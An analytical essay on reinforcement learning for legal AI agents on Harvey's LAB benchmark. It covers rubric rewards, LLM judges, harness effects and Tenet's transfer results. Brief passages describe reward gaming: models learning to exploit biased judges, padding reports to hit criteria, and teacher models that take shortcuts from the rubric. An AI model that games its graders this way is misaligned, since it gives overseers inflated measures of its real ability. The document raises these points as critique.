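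Some sources of legal preference data contain errors. The PoliLegalLM team found wrong reference answers in LawBench's task on reciting statutes, as well as answers that later amendments had made obsolete. A model that quotes the current law loses points when graded against an obsolete answer. The team removed the clear errors and added a date to the remaining questions. LegalRewardBench takes 45 of its pairs from the same task, and its text-overlap score for these pairs favours the answer closer to the reference. The law students who reviewed the pairs may have caught some outdated references, but their rubrics were based on those references.

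Omissions are harder to notice than errors. LRB has few pairs about completeness, so a judge trained on it gets little practice in penalizing answers that leave out an exception. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the training would have looked like a clear success from the total score alone, but a separate coverage score showed that the answers were missing issues.

A reward model needs to be tested on a second benchmark, with different questions and labels from a different source. By this standard, the results of Franzone and colleagues' judge on the American housing questions are better evidence for it than its larger gain on LRB. LexEval is a better check on LegalRewardBench than LawBench is, because LawBench supplied 182 of LegalRewardBench's 1,331 pairs.

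The two benchmarks named LegalRewardBench could in principle be used to test each other's judges, but one is in English and the other in Chinese, so a low score might only reflect the language. A few hundred answers about English-language law, ranked by practising lawyers, would be a more useful test for the Victorian judges. The set should include needless refusals and answers that omit an important exception, the two failures that LRB's length-balanced pairs hardly test.

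## Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark as a training environment

Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026, around the kind of assignment junior lawyers often get at large firms. A partner hands over a folder of documents with a short instruction, and the junior has to work out which documents matter and write something the partner can review. Harvey presented LAB as a way to measure models and as material for training them, and several teams trained open models on it within weeks.

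LAB tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools to open files, search them and write new ones. The model gets its tools, files and instructions from software called a harness. On LAB, the harness can change a model's score as much as training does, which makes it harder to tell what a trained model has learned.

### One task and its rubric

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) illustrates the design with a company takeover. A fictional buyer wants to acquire all of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party rights if the company gets a new owner. A customer might be able to cancel its contract, or a bank might be able to demand early repayment. The buyer needs to know about these rights before it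 closes the deal.

According to its public listing, the task *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts* gives the agent 19 Word documents and an instruction of about 25 words. The instruction asks the agent to review the contracts and an internal memo and produce a "comprehensive deal team report". Eight of the documents are important contracts. Others, such as an extract from an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, may or may not matter. The agent has to find everything it needs in these documents.

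The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's creators planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on the underlying facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One of the simpler criteria is whether the report notes that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the agent to add up the financial exposure across all the contracts, put the necessary consents and waivers on a single timeline, and reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently. An LLM judge passes or fails each criterion separately.

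The instruction does not mention severity ratings or a timeline. A good associate would probably include some of this anyway, and one of the memos in the folder may ask for it. But when the instruction is short and the rubric is long, a model can learn what LAB's graders expect in a "comprehensive" report. Learning this would raise its score on other LAB tasks, even if a particular law firm wants something different.

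LAB's roughly 1,250 tasks cover 24 practice areas and average about 60 criteria each. Harvey created them by breaking real client matters down into the assignments an associate would get, and used a software pipeline to help generate scenarios and documents. Fictional documents are useful for training because law firms cannot hand over their clients' files.

### All-pass scores and partial credit

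LAB's official score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that finding eight of ten risks does not make a report 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This is a good reason to measure models by all-pass rate, since if lawyers still have to search the whole folder for whatever the agent missed, it has saved them much less work than a score of 80% suggests.

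The all-pass rate also magnifies grading mistakes. If a judge rules correctly on 99% of criteria and its errors are independent, a flawless report on the Crestview deal would pass all 57 criteria only about 56% of the time. A single impossible criterion makes a task unpassable. Vals AI notes that Harvey later removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private test set of 120 tasks. If each was in a different task, no model could have passed more than 86% of the tasks.

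These problems are tolerable in a test, but the all-pass rate has a more basic flaw as a reward, which is that models rarely earn it. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports all-pass rates of 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the highest, and 2.1% for GPT-5.5. If a model had a 2.1% chance of passing each task, about 84% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass and so give GRPO no training signal. A small model that never passes would get no signal from any group.

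Two Stanford students who trained a model on LAB for a course project dealt with this by combining partial credit with a bonus:

$$r = 0.8\,c + 0.2\,a$$

Here $c$ is the share of criteria the report meets, and $a$ is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes four reports on the Crestview deal. The table shows their rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Criteria met, of 57 | All-pass reward | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
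|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.56 | −1.20 |
| 48 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| 56 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.79 | +0.19 |
| 57 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.51 |

With the all-pass reward, training discourages the report with one omission as strongly as the report with seventeen. The mixed reward ranks all four reports and still strongly favors meeting every criterion, since the last criterion met adds 0.214 and each of the others adds 0.014.

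If no report in the group is perfect, the bonus is zero for all of them, and the factor of 0.8 cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The reward then has the same effect as the share of criteria met. This probably happened in nearly all of the students' training, because their model never fully passed a test task.

Partial credit brings back the problem that all-pass grading was meant to solve. A report that overlooks an entire issue with four criteria earns 0.74, while one that finds all nine issues but gets five details wrong earns 0.73. Most partners would prefer the second. Harvey addressed this in the reward for its later model, Tenet, by adding a term for the number of legal issues solved in full.

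### Three training runs

A trained open model is useful to law firms because they can run it on their own servers, which helps with confidentiality, and because it is usually cheaper. In the first LAB results, Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task.

Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes experiments with Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026), by Applied Compute, a company that trains specialised models for businesses, gives the most detailed account of a single run. Applied Compute's base model was GLM-5.1, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Stanford students and Baseten both used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. All three runs in the table used reinforcement learning and tested the model on held-out tasks from LAB's public set.

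| | Baseten | Applied Compute | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Held-out tasks | number not given | 180 | 188 |
| Judge for the reward | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Criterion pass rate | 42.5% → 63.0% | 85.3% → 91.3% | 40.3% → 67.5% |
| All-pass rate | not given | 5.9% → 12.6% | 0% → 0% |

The scores are comparable only within a column. Fireworks, another company that hosts and trains open models, tested the untrained GLM-5.1 on a different sample of 100 LAB tasks and got a criterion pass rate of 89.2%. That is four points above Applied Compute's figure for the same model, a difference two thirds as large as the gain from Applied Compute's training.

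### Baseten: learning to read the documents

Baseten's small model gained 20.5 points in only 40 training steps, with the LAB rubrics as its sole reward. Harvey says the held-out tasks had a similar mix to the training tasks, but it does not say which judge graded the held-out tasks.

The model also changed how it researched. At first it relied on grep, a tool that searches files for a word or phrase. By the end of training, it used grep 67% less often and read over 20% more text. The strongest commercial models work in a similar way and often open about 90% of the documents. Training didn't reward the small model for reading itself, so it must have read more because reports based on more reading met more criteria. In a task like the Crestview deal, a search for "change of control" would miss a clause that refers to "a transfer of a majority of shares".

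Reading everything works on LAB partly because the folders are small. According to Applied Compute, nine in ten tasks have less than about 100,000 tokens of source documents, which is a few hundred pages. Real matters can involve thousands of contracts. LAB Diligence, a later Harvey benchmark, has up to 80 million tokens per task, so an agent has to delegate the reading to other agents, which is quite a different skill from opening every file itself. Harvey trained a larger Qwen model to direct such a team, and its criterion pass rate rose from 29.9% to 63.0% on 50 held-out sets of documents.

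Baseten's other experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and a harness with compaction, which periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary so that it does not run out of space. The agent reads one document at a time, and every few documents it writes this summary as a memo with the facts it has found, the open questions and its provisional conclusions. This harness raised the criterion pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 points and multiplied their all-pass rates by 2.6 and 3.7. It barely helped the untrained Qwen model, whose memos left out facts and reasoning it needed later.

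The researchers therefore taught the Qwen model to work in this harness through repeated rounds of SFT. Other models acted as teachers. They did each training task with access to its rubric and kept going until they produced a report that met every criterion. This is another way around the shortage of perfect attempts, because a model passes far more often when it can see the rubric.

A teacher model with the rubric can also take shortcuts that harm the student's training. If the rubric includes the fact that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive, the teacher can go straight to the right clause without giving a reason for looking there. A student trained to imitate this learns to jump to conclusions. To reduce this risk, the researchers did not show teachers the expected answer or the judge's feedback. When a first attempt fell short, they gave the teacher a chance to find the gap on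 its own, and they left what had prompted the correction out of the training text.

This precaution is sensible but removes only part of the problem. LAB's criteria often state facts that the report should contain, so a teacher with the rubric already has much of the answer. Harvey reports that the trained model scored in the range of the leading closed models on 120 held-out tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Readers cannot tell from this result how much of the improvement came from better legal analysis and how much came from the model writing better memos to itself.

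### Applied Compute: why failures cluster

Applied Compute started with a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, which already met 85% of the criteria. After training, it had a higher criterion pass rate than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in the same harness, though Opus still had a higher all-pass rate. Both commercial models now have successors. GLM-5.1's all-pass rate rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, or from about 11 of the 180 test tasks to about 23. If the two scores came from independent samples, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real.

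The all-pass rate is surprisingly high for a model that fails nearly one criterion in eleven. The 180 tasks have roughly 10,000 criteria, or 56 each. If every criterion had an independent 91.3% chance of passing, the chance of passing all 56 would be

$$0.913^{56} \approx 0.006,$$

or about one task in the whole test. The trained model completed 23. Differences in rubric length explain some of this, since a short rubric is easier to complete. But for independent failures to produce a 12.6% all-pass rate, a typical rubric would have to have only about 23 criteria. Failures must therefore cluster, with some reports failing many criteria at once and others failing none.

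Stronger models show the same pattern. In Vals AI's November 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and completed 27.1% of tasks. If each task had 56 criteria and the model met each one independently of the others, it would have completed about 12%.

Clustering matters because a model can raise its average substantially by avoiding a few complete failures. If it doesn't save a report, it fails every criterion for that report, however good its analysis is. Fixing this on one task raises the average as much as adding a missing fact to each of 56 other reports.

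### How much of the gain was legal skill?

Applied Compute looked at which criteria the model had learned to pass and identified three kinds of improvement:

| What improved | Criteria that went from fail to pass |
|---|---|
| Exact figures and specific statements | 243 |
| Producing the required file | 185 |
| Staying within the source documents | 70 |

These total 498 if none is counted twice. The six-point gain in the overall score corresponds to about 600 criteria, net of those that went from pass to fail. The three kinds therefore explain a substantial part of the improvement, though the exact share is unclear.

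The 185 criteria for producing a file equal the full rubrics of only three or four tasks. For example, one task was to write a briefing paper on a proposed acquisition of a company called Prism. The untrained model met only 6.1% of the criteria. It wrote its own script to create a Word document instead of using the tool provided, and the script crashed. It then looked for the document in the wrong folder. The trained model used the right tool, checked the result and met 80.3% of the criteria. This task accounts for about 0.4 points of the six-point rise in the average.

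Saving a file in the right place is necessary because a lawyer can't review a missing report, but it is not a legal skill. The exact habits a model learns may be useless in a firm whose software has different tools and folders. This part of the gain is best described as learning to work in LAB's environment.

The improvement in exactness is not specific to legal work either. Before training, GLM-5.1 sometimes rounded 1.9 to 2 in the middle of a calculation, which could badly distort an estimate of a deal's cost. Accountants and engineers also need to avoid rounding too early. Some of the 243 criteria may also reflect the graders' preference for detail. In the Prism paper, the trained model wrote that certain hospital contracts brought in $76 million a year, or 30.8% of revenue, while the untrained model made general statements such as "post-merger pricing power will increase". The specific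 statement is more useful to a client if the figures are right and relevant.

Lawyers would probably value the improvement in grounding most, because an invented fact can do more harm than a missing one, but it was the smallest of the three improvements. Before training, the model discussed the wrong acquisition in part of the Prism paper and made claims without evidence from the documents. Such errors became rarer even though the reward didn't penalize them separately, plausibly because a report about the wrong deal also fails the criteria about the right one.

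Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* and Applied Compute's own account both conclude that the gains reflect "real legal competence". The breakdown supports the more modest claim that the model became more reliable at producing detailed documents from a folder of sources, which is a large part of a junior lawyer's job. None of the three categories shows that it got better at interpreting a clause or judging how serious a risk is. It may have done so on some of the remaining criteria, which the companies did not break down.

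The results by practice area are inconclusive. Antitrust improved the most, followed by intellectual property and energy, while a few areas with little training data got slightly worse. This could mean that the model learned some law in the areas it practised most. But 180 tasks across 24 areas is an average of 7.5 per area, and the Prism paper appears to be an antitrust task. In an area of that size, the rise in that task's score from 6.1% to 80.3% would alone lift the area's average by about ten points.

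The researchers could better separate the two kinds of learning by putting the untrained model's text for each task in a correctly named Word file and grading it again. Any remaining gap between the two models' scores would come from the content of the reports.

The model's tool use supports the same conclusion. During training, GLM-5.1 made fewer calls to read files, whereas Baseten's small model made more. On the Prism task, GLM-5.1's tool calls fell from 104 to 42, and the text they returned fell from 461,000 tokens to 250,000. Both models learned to handle folders of LAB's size with the tools they had, but they started with different problems. The small model had read too little, while GLM-5.1 had filled its limited context with material it did not need, including over 200,000 characters from a single spreadsheet.

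### Choosing a judge the training can afford

Training on LAB requires many rulings from the judge model. Eight attempts at an average task need 480, and a training run covers hundreds of tasks. The original LAB setup called the judge model separately for every criterion. Applied Compute found that switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5 Mini and grading 16 criteria per call cut the cost by a factor of 40. It chose a more cautious four criteria per call for its evaluations.

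To test whether a cheaper judge was good enough, the company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 50 tasks, which gave it more than 2,500 criteria to grade. The same two models then graded the work and agreed on over 95% of the rulings, and the researchers treated the rulings they agreed on as correct. GPT-5 Mini matched more than 97% of these, GPT-5 Nano about 95%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which supplied the reward in Baseten's run, 82%.

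These figures are limited evidence that Haiku grades reliably. In other tests on LAB, strong models met between 85% and 91% of the criteria. If the same was true here, a judge that passed every criterion would have matched roughly that share of the rulings, more than Haiku did. The comparison also left out the criteria on which GPT-5.5 and Opus disagreed, which were probably the hardest to grade. No lawyer checked the rest.

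Even so, Baseten's model improved by 20 points with Haiku as its judge. The large number of criteria helps to explain why. If Haiku gets 18% of rulings wrong at random, the error in the score for a report with 60 criteria is only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{60}} \approx 0.05,$$

because most of the mistakes cancel out. Five points is small enough for GRPO to tell a poor report from a decent one. It becomes a problem for a model like GLM-5.1, whose reports on a task may differ by only a few points. Mistakes that consistently favour one style do not cancel out at all, and a model can learn to exploit them.

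### The Stanford project: training against a better harness

The Stanford students asked whether a small model could learn to work without a good harness. They compared LAB's default harness with one they had built for legal work, which first identifies the type of assignment, such as drafting or comparing documents. The model then records its findings, figures and clauses in a fixed structure and links each one to a source. It writes the final document from these notes, and the harness makes it repair any parts that fail a check.

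The students split LAB into 875 tasks for training, 188 for development and 188 for the final test, keeping similar tasks in the same group so that no test task had a close variant in the training set. GPT-5.4-mini graded every run. The table shows the criterion pass rates on the final test.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Default harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.29% | 69.14% |
| SFT on work done in the legal harness | 39.91% | 62.67% |
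| Matching the harnessed model on its own text | 37.22% | not reported |
| Matching the harnessed model on the student's attempts | 45.85% | not reported |
| GRPO | 67.49% | not reported |

The legal harness alone added almost 29 points without any change to the model's weights. The untrained model could therefore already meet 69% of the criteria when the harness provided instructions for organising the work. A similar gain from training does not necessarily show that the model has learned more law.

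SFT on examples from the legal harness made no useful difference under the default harness, presumably because the examples relied on prompts and checks that the default harness lacked. The next two methods trained the model to give each token a probability close to the one that the same kind of model would give it in the legal harness. This helped only when the training used the model's own attempts, which contained the mistakes it made.

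GRPO recovered 94% of the legal harness's advantage by rewarding whatever worked in the default harness. This could save a firm money, since the trained model does not have to go through the legal harness's extra steps every time. However, the model may not have learned the same procedure, and might have met different criteria by different means. Testing the GRPO model in the legal harness would help to show whether it did, because a score well above 69% would suggest that training and the harness contributed different things.

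The students conclude that the harness matters more than any training method they tried. For GRPO the difference is only 1.65 points, and it may be due to chance. They calculated standard errors of about 0.44 points by treating all 11,151 test criteria as independent. Criteria for the same report tend to pass or fail together, which makes the real uncertainty larger. With 59 criteria per task and a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the standard errors would grow by a factor of

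$$\sqrt{1 + 58 \times 0.1} \approx 2.6,$$

and the gap between GRPO and the harness would shrink to about one standard error. The gains of 27 and 29 points over the untrained model are far too large for this correction to matter.

No version of the small model completed any of the 188 tasks. After GRPO, it still failed about 19 criteria on an average task. A lawyer would have to redo much of that work, so the large rise in partial credit had little practical value by the standard LAB was designed around. The gain may still be a step towards a useful model. The all-pass rate did not reflect it because that rate stayed at zero, while the criterion pass rate alone would have overstated its usefulness.

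### When a harness fits only one model

When the students also tried their legal harness on GPT-5.5, the model's criterion pass rate fell from 85.48% to 75.63%. They had developed the harness through about 200 rounds of automated search with Qwen3.5-9B, keeping whatever helped that model, and corrected the results with a coding agent. Fixed steps and structured notes can stop a small model from losing track of a long assignment, but a stronger model may do better using its own approach.

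This result shows that the harness was fitted to the small model. The harness may also have been fitted to LAB, because searching through hundreds of harnesses for a high benchmark score is a form of selection, like training many models and keeping the best one. For instance, a successful harness might prompt the agent for the severity ratings and dollar amounts that LAB's rubrics often require. The held-out tasks guard against a harness that works only on particular folders, but they share LAB's general style. The students could test whether the harness was fitted to LAB by running the small model, with and without the harness, on legal assignments from another benchmark.

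Other teams also found that the effect of a harness depends on the model. Applied Compute improved LAB's default harness by limiting the length of tool outputs, repairing faulty tool calls, adding compaction and reminding the agent to produce its files. Almost every model did much better, but GLM-5.1 scored about the same until the company trained it in the new harness. This supports Harvey's view that developers should work on the model and harness together. It also complicates the comparison between the trained GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which used the same harness but were not trained in it.

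A harness can also bring in a second model. Fireworks let GLM-5.1 consult Claude Opus 4.7 whenever it was unsure, which it did less than once per task on average. Together they completed 18 of 100 tasks for $368, while GLM-5.1 alone completed 12 for $121 and Opus alone completed 14 for $954. Fireworks also trained Kimi K2.6 on its own successful attempts, which raised the number of tasks it completed from 11 to 15. These differences are small for a sample of 100. Even if the trained Kimi model completed the same 11 tasks and four more, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in sixteen.

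Fireworks then trained Kimi K2.6 with a reward for each criterion, and the model's mean score rose from 86.3% to 88.6%. But the smoothed score during this run started at 82%, although the starting model was supposedly the same one that had scored 86.3%. Most of the final improvement came in a single step near the end, from 86.4% to 88.2%. Fireworks measured progress on its 100 evaluation tasks throughout the run, so it is hard to rule out that training stopped when the score happened to be high.

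Later changes to the harness can erase some of the advantage a model gained from training. Vals AI's November version of LAB has compaction, a reminder for models that stop too early, and a correction to the file tools so that reports saved under certain folder names reach the judges. Before that correction, a model could write a sound report and fail every criterion because of where it had saved the file. Training could teach a model to avoid those folder names, but with the corrected harness even an untrained model can use them safely. The 185 criteria that GLM-5.1 gained by producing its files are the part of its improvement most likely to disappear after such changes.

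## Harvey Tenet and whether the gains carry over to other tests

The teams that trained on LAB tested their models mainly on more LAB tasks. Harvey tested more widely with Tenet, its first post-trained open-weight model, which Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026) covered in August. Harvey and Fireworks made Tenet by training Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on about 1,750 legal assignments built like LAB tasks. Harvey reported results on nine benchmarks, several of them from other organisations.

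### How Harvey trained Tenet

The training assignments average 50 rubric criteria each. Harvey combined synthetic material, public legal data and work by human experts, and used no customer data. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI, helped build the expert data and correct the synthetic data.

The reward has three main parts:

$$R = w_c\,c + w_s\,s + b\,a$$

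As in the Stanford students' reward, $c$ is the share of criteria met, and $a$ is 1 only when the work meets every criterion. The new term, $s$, counts the legal issues that the work solves. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and the bonus $b$ are constants whose values Harvey does not give.

The issue term could stop partial credit from favouring a report that misses a whole issue, but only if Harvey counted an issue as solved despite a wrong detail. For example, one report on the Crestview takeover might miss an issue with four criteria, while another gets one detail wrong in each of five issues. If the reward gave equal weight to the share of criteria met and the share of issues solved, the first report would earn 0.91 before any bonus. The second would earn 0.96 if issues with a wrong detail still counted as solved, but only 0.68 if they didn't. Harvey doesn't say which definition it used.

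A small extra term favours shorter documents within each group of attempts. Without it, a model could raise its score by adding any facts that a criterion might mention, and a partner would have to read them all. Harvey also rewarded attempts that produced equally good work with fewer tokens.

The judge during training was Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model. Harvey chose it after comparing several candidates with larger and more expensive models. When the attempts in a group had nearly equal scores, the system graded them again. On a 50-criterion rubric, one wrong ruling changes $c$ by 0.02. If eight reports score between 0.90 and 0.92, that mistake can move a report from the bottom of the group to the top. Dividing by the small standard deviation then turns the mistake into a strong training signal.

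### GSPO and long assignments

Harvey used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. Both compute advantages within a group of attempts. The model has usually changed a little between writing an attempt and learning from it, and the two methods account for this change differently.

With Tenet this delay was unavoidable. One attempt could take more than 1,000 turns, so some copies of the model kept working while the trainer updated the weights from attempts that had already finished. To correct for the delay, GRPO compares the probability of each token under the new and old weights:

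$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It multiplies the advantage by this ratio token by token, and limits the effect of ratios far from 1. GSPO instead takes the geometric mean over all $n$ tokens of the attempt:

$$s_{\text{seq}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token report has become three times as probable and the others have not changed. Before any limit applies, GRPO gives that token a weight of 3, while GSPO gives every token in the report a weight of $3^{1/1000} \approx 1.001$. The reward is for the whole report, so it makes sense to correct at that level too, and doing so prevents one odd token from dominating an update.

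Odd tokens are a particular problem with Kimi K3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. Tiny rounding differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can send a token through different parts of the network and change its probability. Harvey and Fireworks matched the two systems closely and made the trainer reuse each token's original route. As a safeguard, they still dropped individual tokens with very high ratios from the update.

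Harvey did not change all of Kimi K3's original weights. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At Harvey's setting, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the correction has about one million adjustable numbers instead of 64 million. This limits how training can alter the model, and may partly explain why Tenet lost little of what Kimi K3 already knew. The training took two months on about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips.

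### Results on nearby and more distant tests

The table starts with the test closest to the training tasks. The PRBench scores come from Harvey, and the rest come from Fireworks' *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work*.

| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | Tenet (%) | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | 10.8 | 19.7 | Vals AI for Kimi K3, Harvey for Tenet |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3 | 11.3 | Harvey |
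| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 74.0 | Mercor for Kimi K3, Harvey for Tenet |
| Redline Bench | 49.3 | 55.5 | Crosby for Kimi K3, Harvey for Tenet |
| PRBench, hard subset | 36.0 | 36.8 | Harvey |

The first two rows are all-pass rates. On LAB's 120 held-out tasks, the scores correspond to about 24 completed tasks for Tenet and 13 for Kimi K3. Fireworks puts the cost per task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3. Dividing by the all-pass rates gives about $30 per completed task for Tenet and $52 for Kimi K3.

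The two models ran under slightly different conditions. Harvey ran Tenet with a "finish" tool, which an agent calls when its work is complete, and took Kimi K3's score from the Vals AI leaderboard. Harvey later added this tool to its public harness. Vals AI adopted it along with the other changes in its new version of the test, and reran every model. Kimi K3 then scored 12.92% at $4.14 per task, or about $32 per completed task, without any extra training. Tenet might have improved under the new conditions too, but it isn't on the October leaderboard. An unknown part of the nine-point gain therefore comes from the harness.

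LAB Contracts, another Harvey benchmark, has 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts for a company's in-house legal department. Harvey ran both models itself, so the comparison is cleaner, but the test has only 50 held-out tasks, so the two-point gain amounts to one task. Harvey describes this as completing 20% more tasks, which is accurate but makes a very small difference sound substantial.

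The gain was surprisingly small for a test that Harvey built in the same style as LAB. Contract drafting may need skills that the training assignments did not cover well. Or Tenet may have met many more criteria without completing many more tasks, which an all-pass rate would not show.

LAB's all-pass rate is also a poor measure of a model's general ability. On the Vals AI leaderboard of October 30, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 7.08% of tasks, while MiMo V2.6 Flash, which cost nine cents per task, passed 13.33%. A model can evidently be excellent at other work and still omit details that LAB's rubrics require.

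### APEX Agents: separating training from the harness

APEX Agents, made by Mercor, tests agents on long assignments in simulated workplaces. Practising lawyers wrote the tasks in its corporate law section. Tenet scored 15.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and Harvey says Tenet had not seen the benchmark during training. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness and compared its score with one Mercor had obtained for Kimi K3 in a different harness.

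Mercor's harness offers the model a set of structured tools for opening and editing files. Harvey's gives it direct access to the files through a command line. Harvey also ran the untrained Kimi K3 this way, which makes it possible to divide the gain:

| | Mercor's harness | Harvey's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 58.8% | 67.5% |
| Tenet | not reported | 74.0% |

The harness alone added 8.7 points, more than half of the headline gain, and training added the other 6.5. A score for Tenet in Mercor's harness would show whether the 6.5 points depend on Harvey's tools.

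Harvey's harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2, so Harvey used Mercor's published scores for models other than Tenet in its main comparison. That avoids penalising GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives Tenet the benefit of a harness that also suits its base model. *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly's Stanford project on LAB, had similarly found that a harness greatly improved a small model but made GPT-5.5 worse.

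The remaining 6.5 points are still a useful gain on tasks that Harvey did not write. However, Mercor both made this benchmark and supplied expert data for Tenet's training. If Mercor recruits lawyers for both projects and teaches them to write assignments and rubrics in the same way, the training may prepare a model for the style of the test even if no test tasks leaked.

### Redline Bench: a different kind of assignment

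Redline Bench is better evidence that the training works outside Harvey's environment. Crosby, an AI-based law firm, designed it to test contract negotiation. A model edits a contract with tracked changes, the other side replies, and the model responds to the new draft. LAB assignments end when the agent hands in its work, so they did not train Tenet to negotiate over several turns.

Suppose a supplier's draft limits its liability to one month's fees. The customer's lawyer raises the limit to two years' fees, and the supplier offers six months but adds an exception that removes all the contract's protection for data breaches. A good reply has to address both changes. A model that reads only the number would accept a deal that is worse than it looks. LAB rewards careful reading of long documents, which should help a model catch the exception.

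On Redline Bench, Harvey ran Tenet with Crosby's standard harness, scripts and judges, so the 6.2-point gain cannot come from Harvey's file tools, unlike much of the gain on APEX Agents. The base model's score comes from Crosby, so the two runs may differ in smaller ways. Fireworks concludes that the learned behaviour transferred across both benchmarks and harnesses, but only the Redline Bench result supports the claim about harnesses.

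The tests use different metrics, so gains in points are hard to compare. A rough alternative is to treat each score as a probability of success and compare the odds. Training multiplied the odds by about 2.0 on LAB, 1.4 on APEX Agents within Harvey's harness, 1.3 on Redline Bench and 1.2 on LAB Contracts. The difference in harnesses inflates LAB's figure, and an all-pass rate can rise steeply when a model improves only a little on each criterion. Even so, the largest gain was on LAB, the test that most resembles the training tasks.

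### Little change on legal knowledge

PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, does not give the model a folder to search. Experts in law and finance wrote its difficult professional questions and the rubrics for grading the answers. On its hard subset of 250 questions, Tenet met 36.8% of the rubric criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0%. Harvey reports that this difference is not statistically significant.

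Kimi K3 missed nearly two thirds of the criteria on this test, so it had plenty of room to improve. If Tenet's training had made it much better at legal analysis in general, one would expect some improvement here, though chance could still hide a gain of a point or two. But in Harvey's training assignments, the folder contains everything the agent needs, so they reward finding and using information more than already knowing it.

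On LegalBench and on two older contract tests, CUAD and MAUD, the aim was to check that Tenet had not become worse. Fireworks reports no significant decline on any of them. CUAD has 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 41 kinds of clause, such as those on a change of control. A model has to find the same passages. In the version that Harvey used, a passage counts as found if its overlap with the experts' passage is at least

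$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = 0.5,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words. If the experts marked a clause of 40 words and the model returns a 60-word passage containing it, the overlap is about 0.67 and the answer counts. Returning a whole 100-word paragraph gives 0.40 and fails. The score is the F1 for these matches.

MAUD contains 92 questions about 152 merger agreements, such as whether the buyer pays in cash, shares or both. Harvey sampled 20 examples per question and measured how often a model chose the right option. On both tests, Harvey scored all the models the same way instead of using the original metrics, because those require token probabilities that are unavailable for most commercial models.

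The LegalBench comparison is less reliable. Harvey took other models' scores from Vals AI but ran Tenet itself, using a feature that forces answers into a form the exact-match check accepts. This is a reasonable way to measure legal knowledge, but it would have hidden any increase in wordiness caused by the training. LegalBench also takes dozens of its tasks from CUAD and MAUD, so the three results are not independent evidence.

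The test on APEX, Mercor's earlier benchmark, was the most independent. Mercor ran Tenet on 100 held-out tasks for junior lawyers at large firms and did not show Harvey the tasks or the individual scores. Fireworks reports that Tenet scored about the same as Kimi K3 there too. So the training seems to have made Kimi K3 better at working through files without greatly improving or harming its legal knowledge.

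Harvey did not rely on Tenet's training even for all document tasks. It trained separate models for very large document collections, for filling in tables from thousands of documents, and for searching a firm's past work. For LAB Diligence, Harvey and Baseten used GLM-5.2 to lead a team of agents. Training raised the model's criterion pass rate from 46.1% to 60.1%, mainly because it had delegated too little of the reading before training. Harvey does not report how Tenet performs on these assignments.

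### A stronger starting model in November

In November 2026, Harvey announced that Muse Spark Open, after post-training, had an all-pass rate above 30% on LAB (何, 2026, *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成*). Meta had released the model the month before. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

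Most of that score predates Harvey's training. Muse Spark Open had already reached 25.00% on the October 30 Vals AI leaderboard, well above Tenet's 19.7% in August. A law firm that had paid for Tenet's two months of training could have got a higher LAB score soon afterwards by switching to a newer model, although the harness had changed in between and Muse Spark Open cost $13.63 per task.

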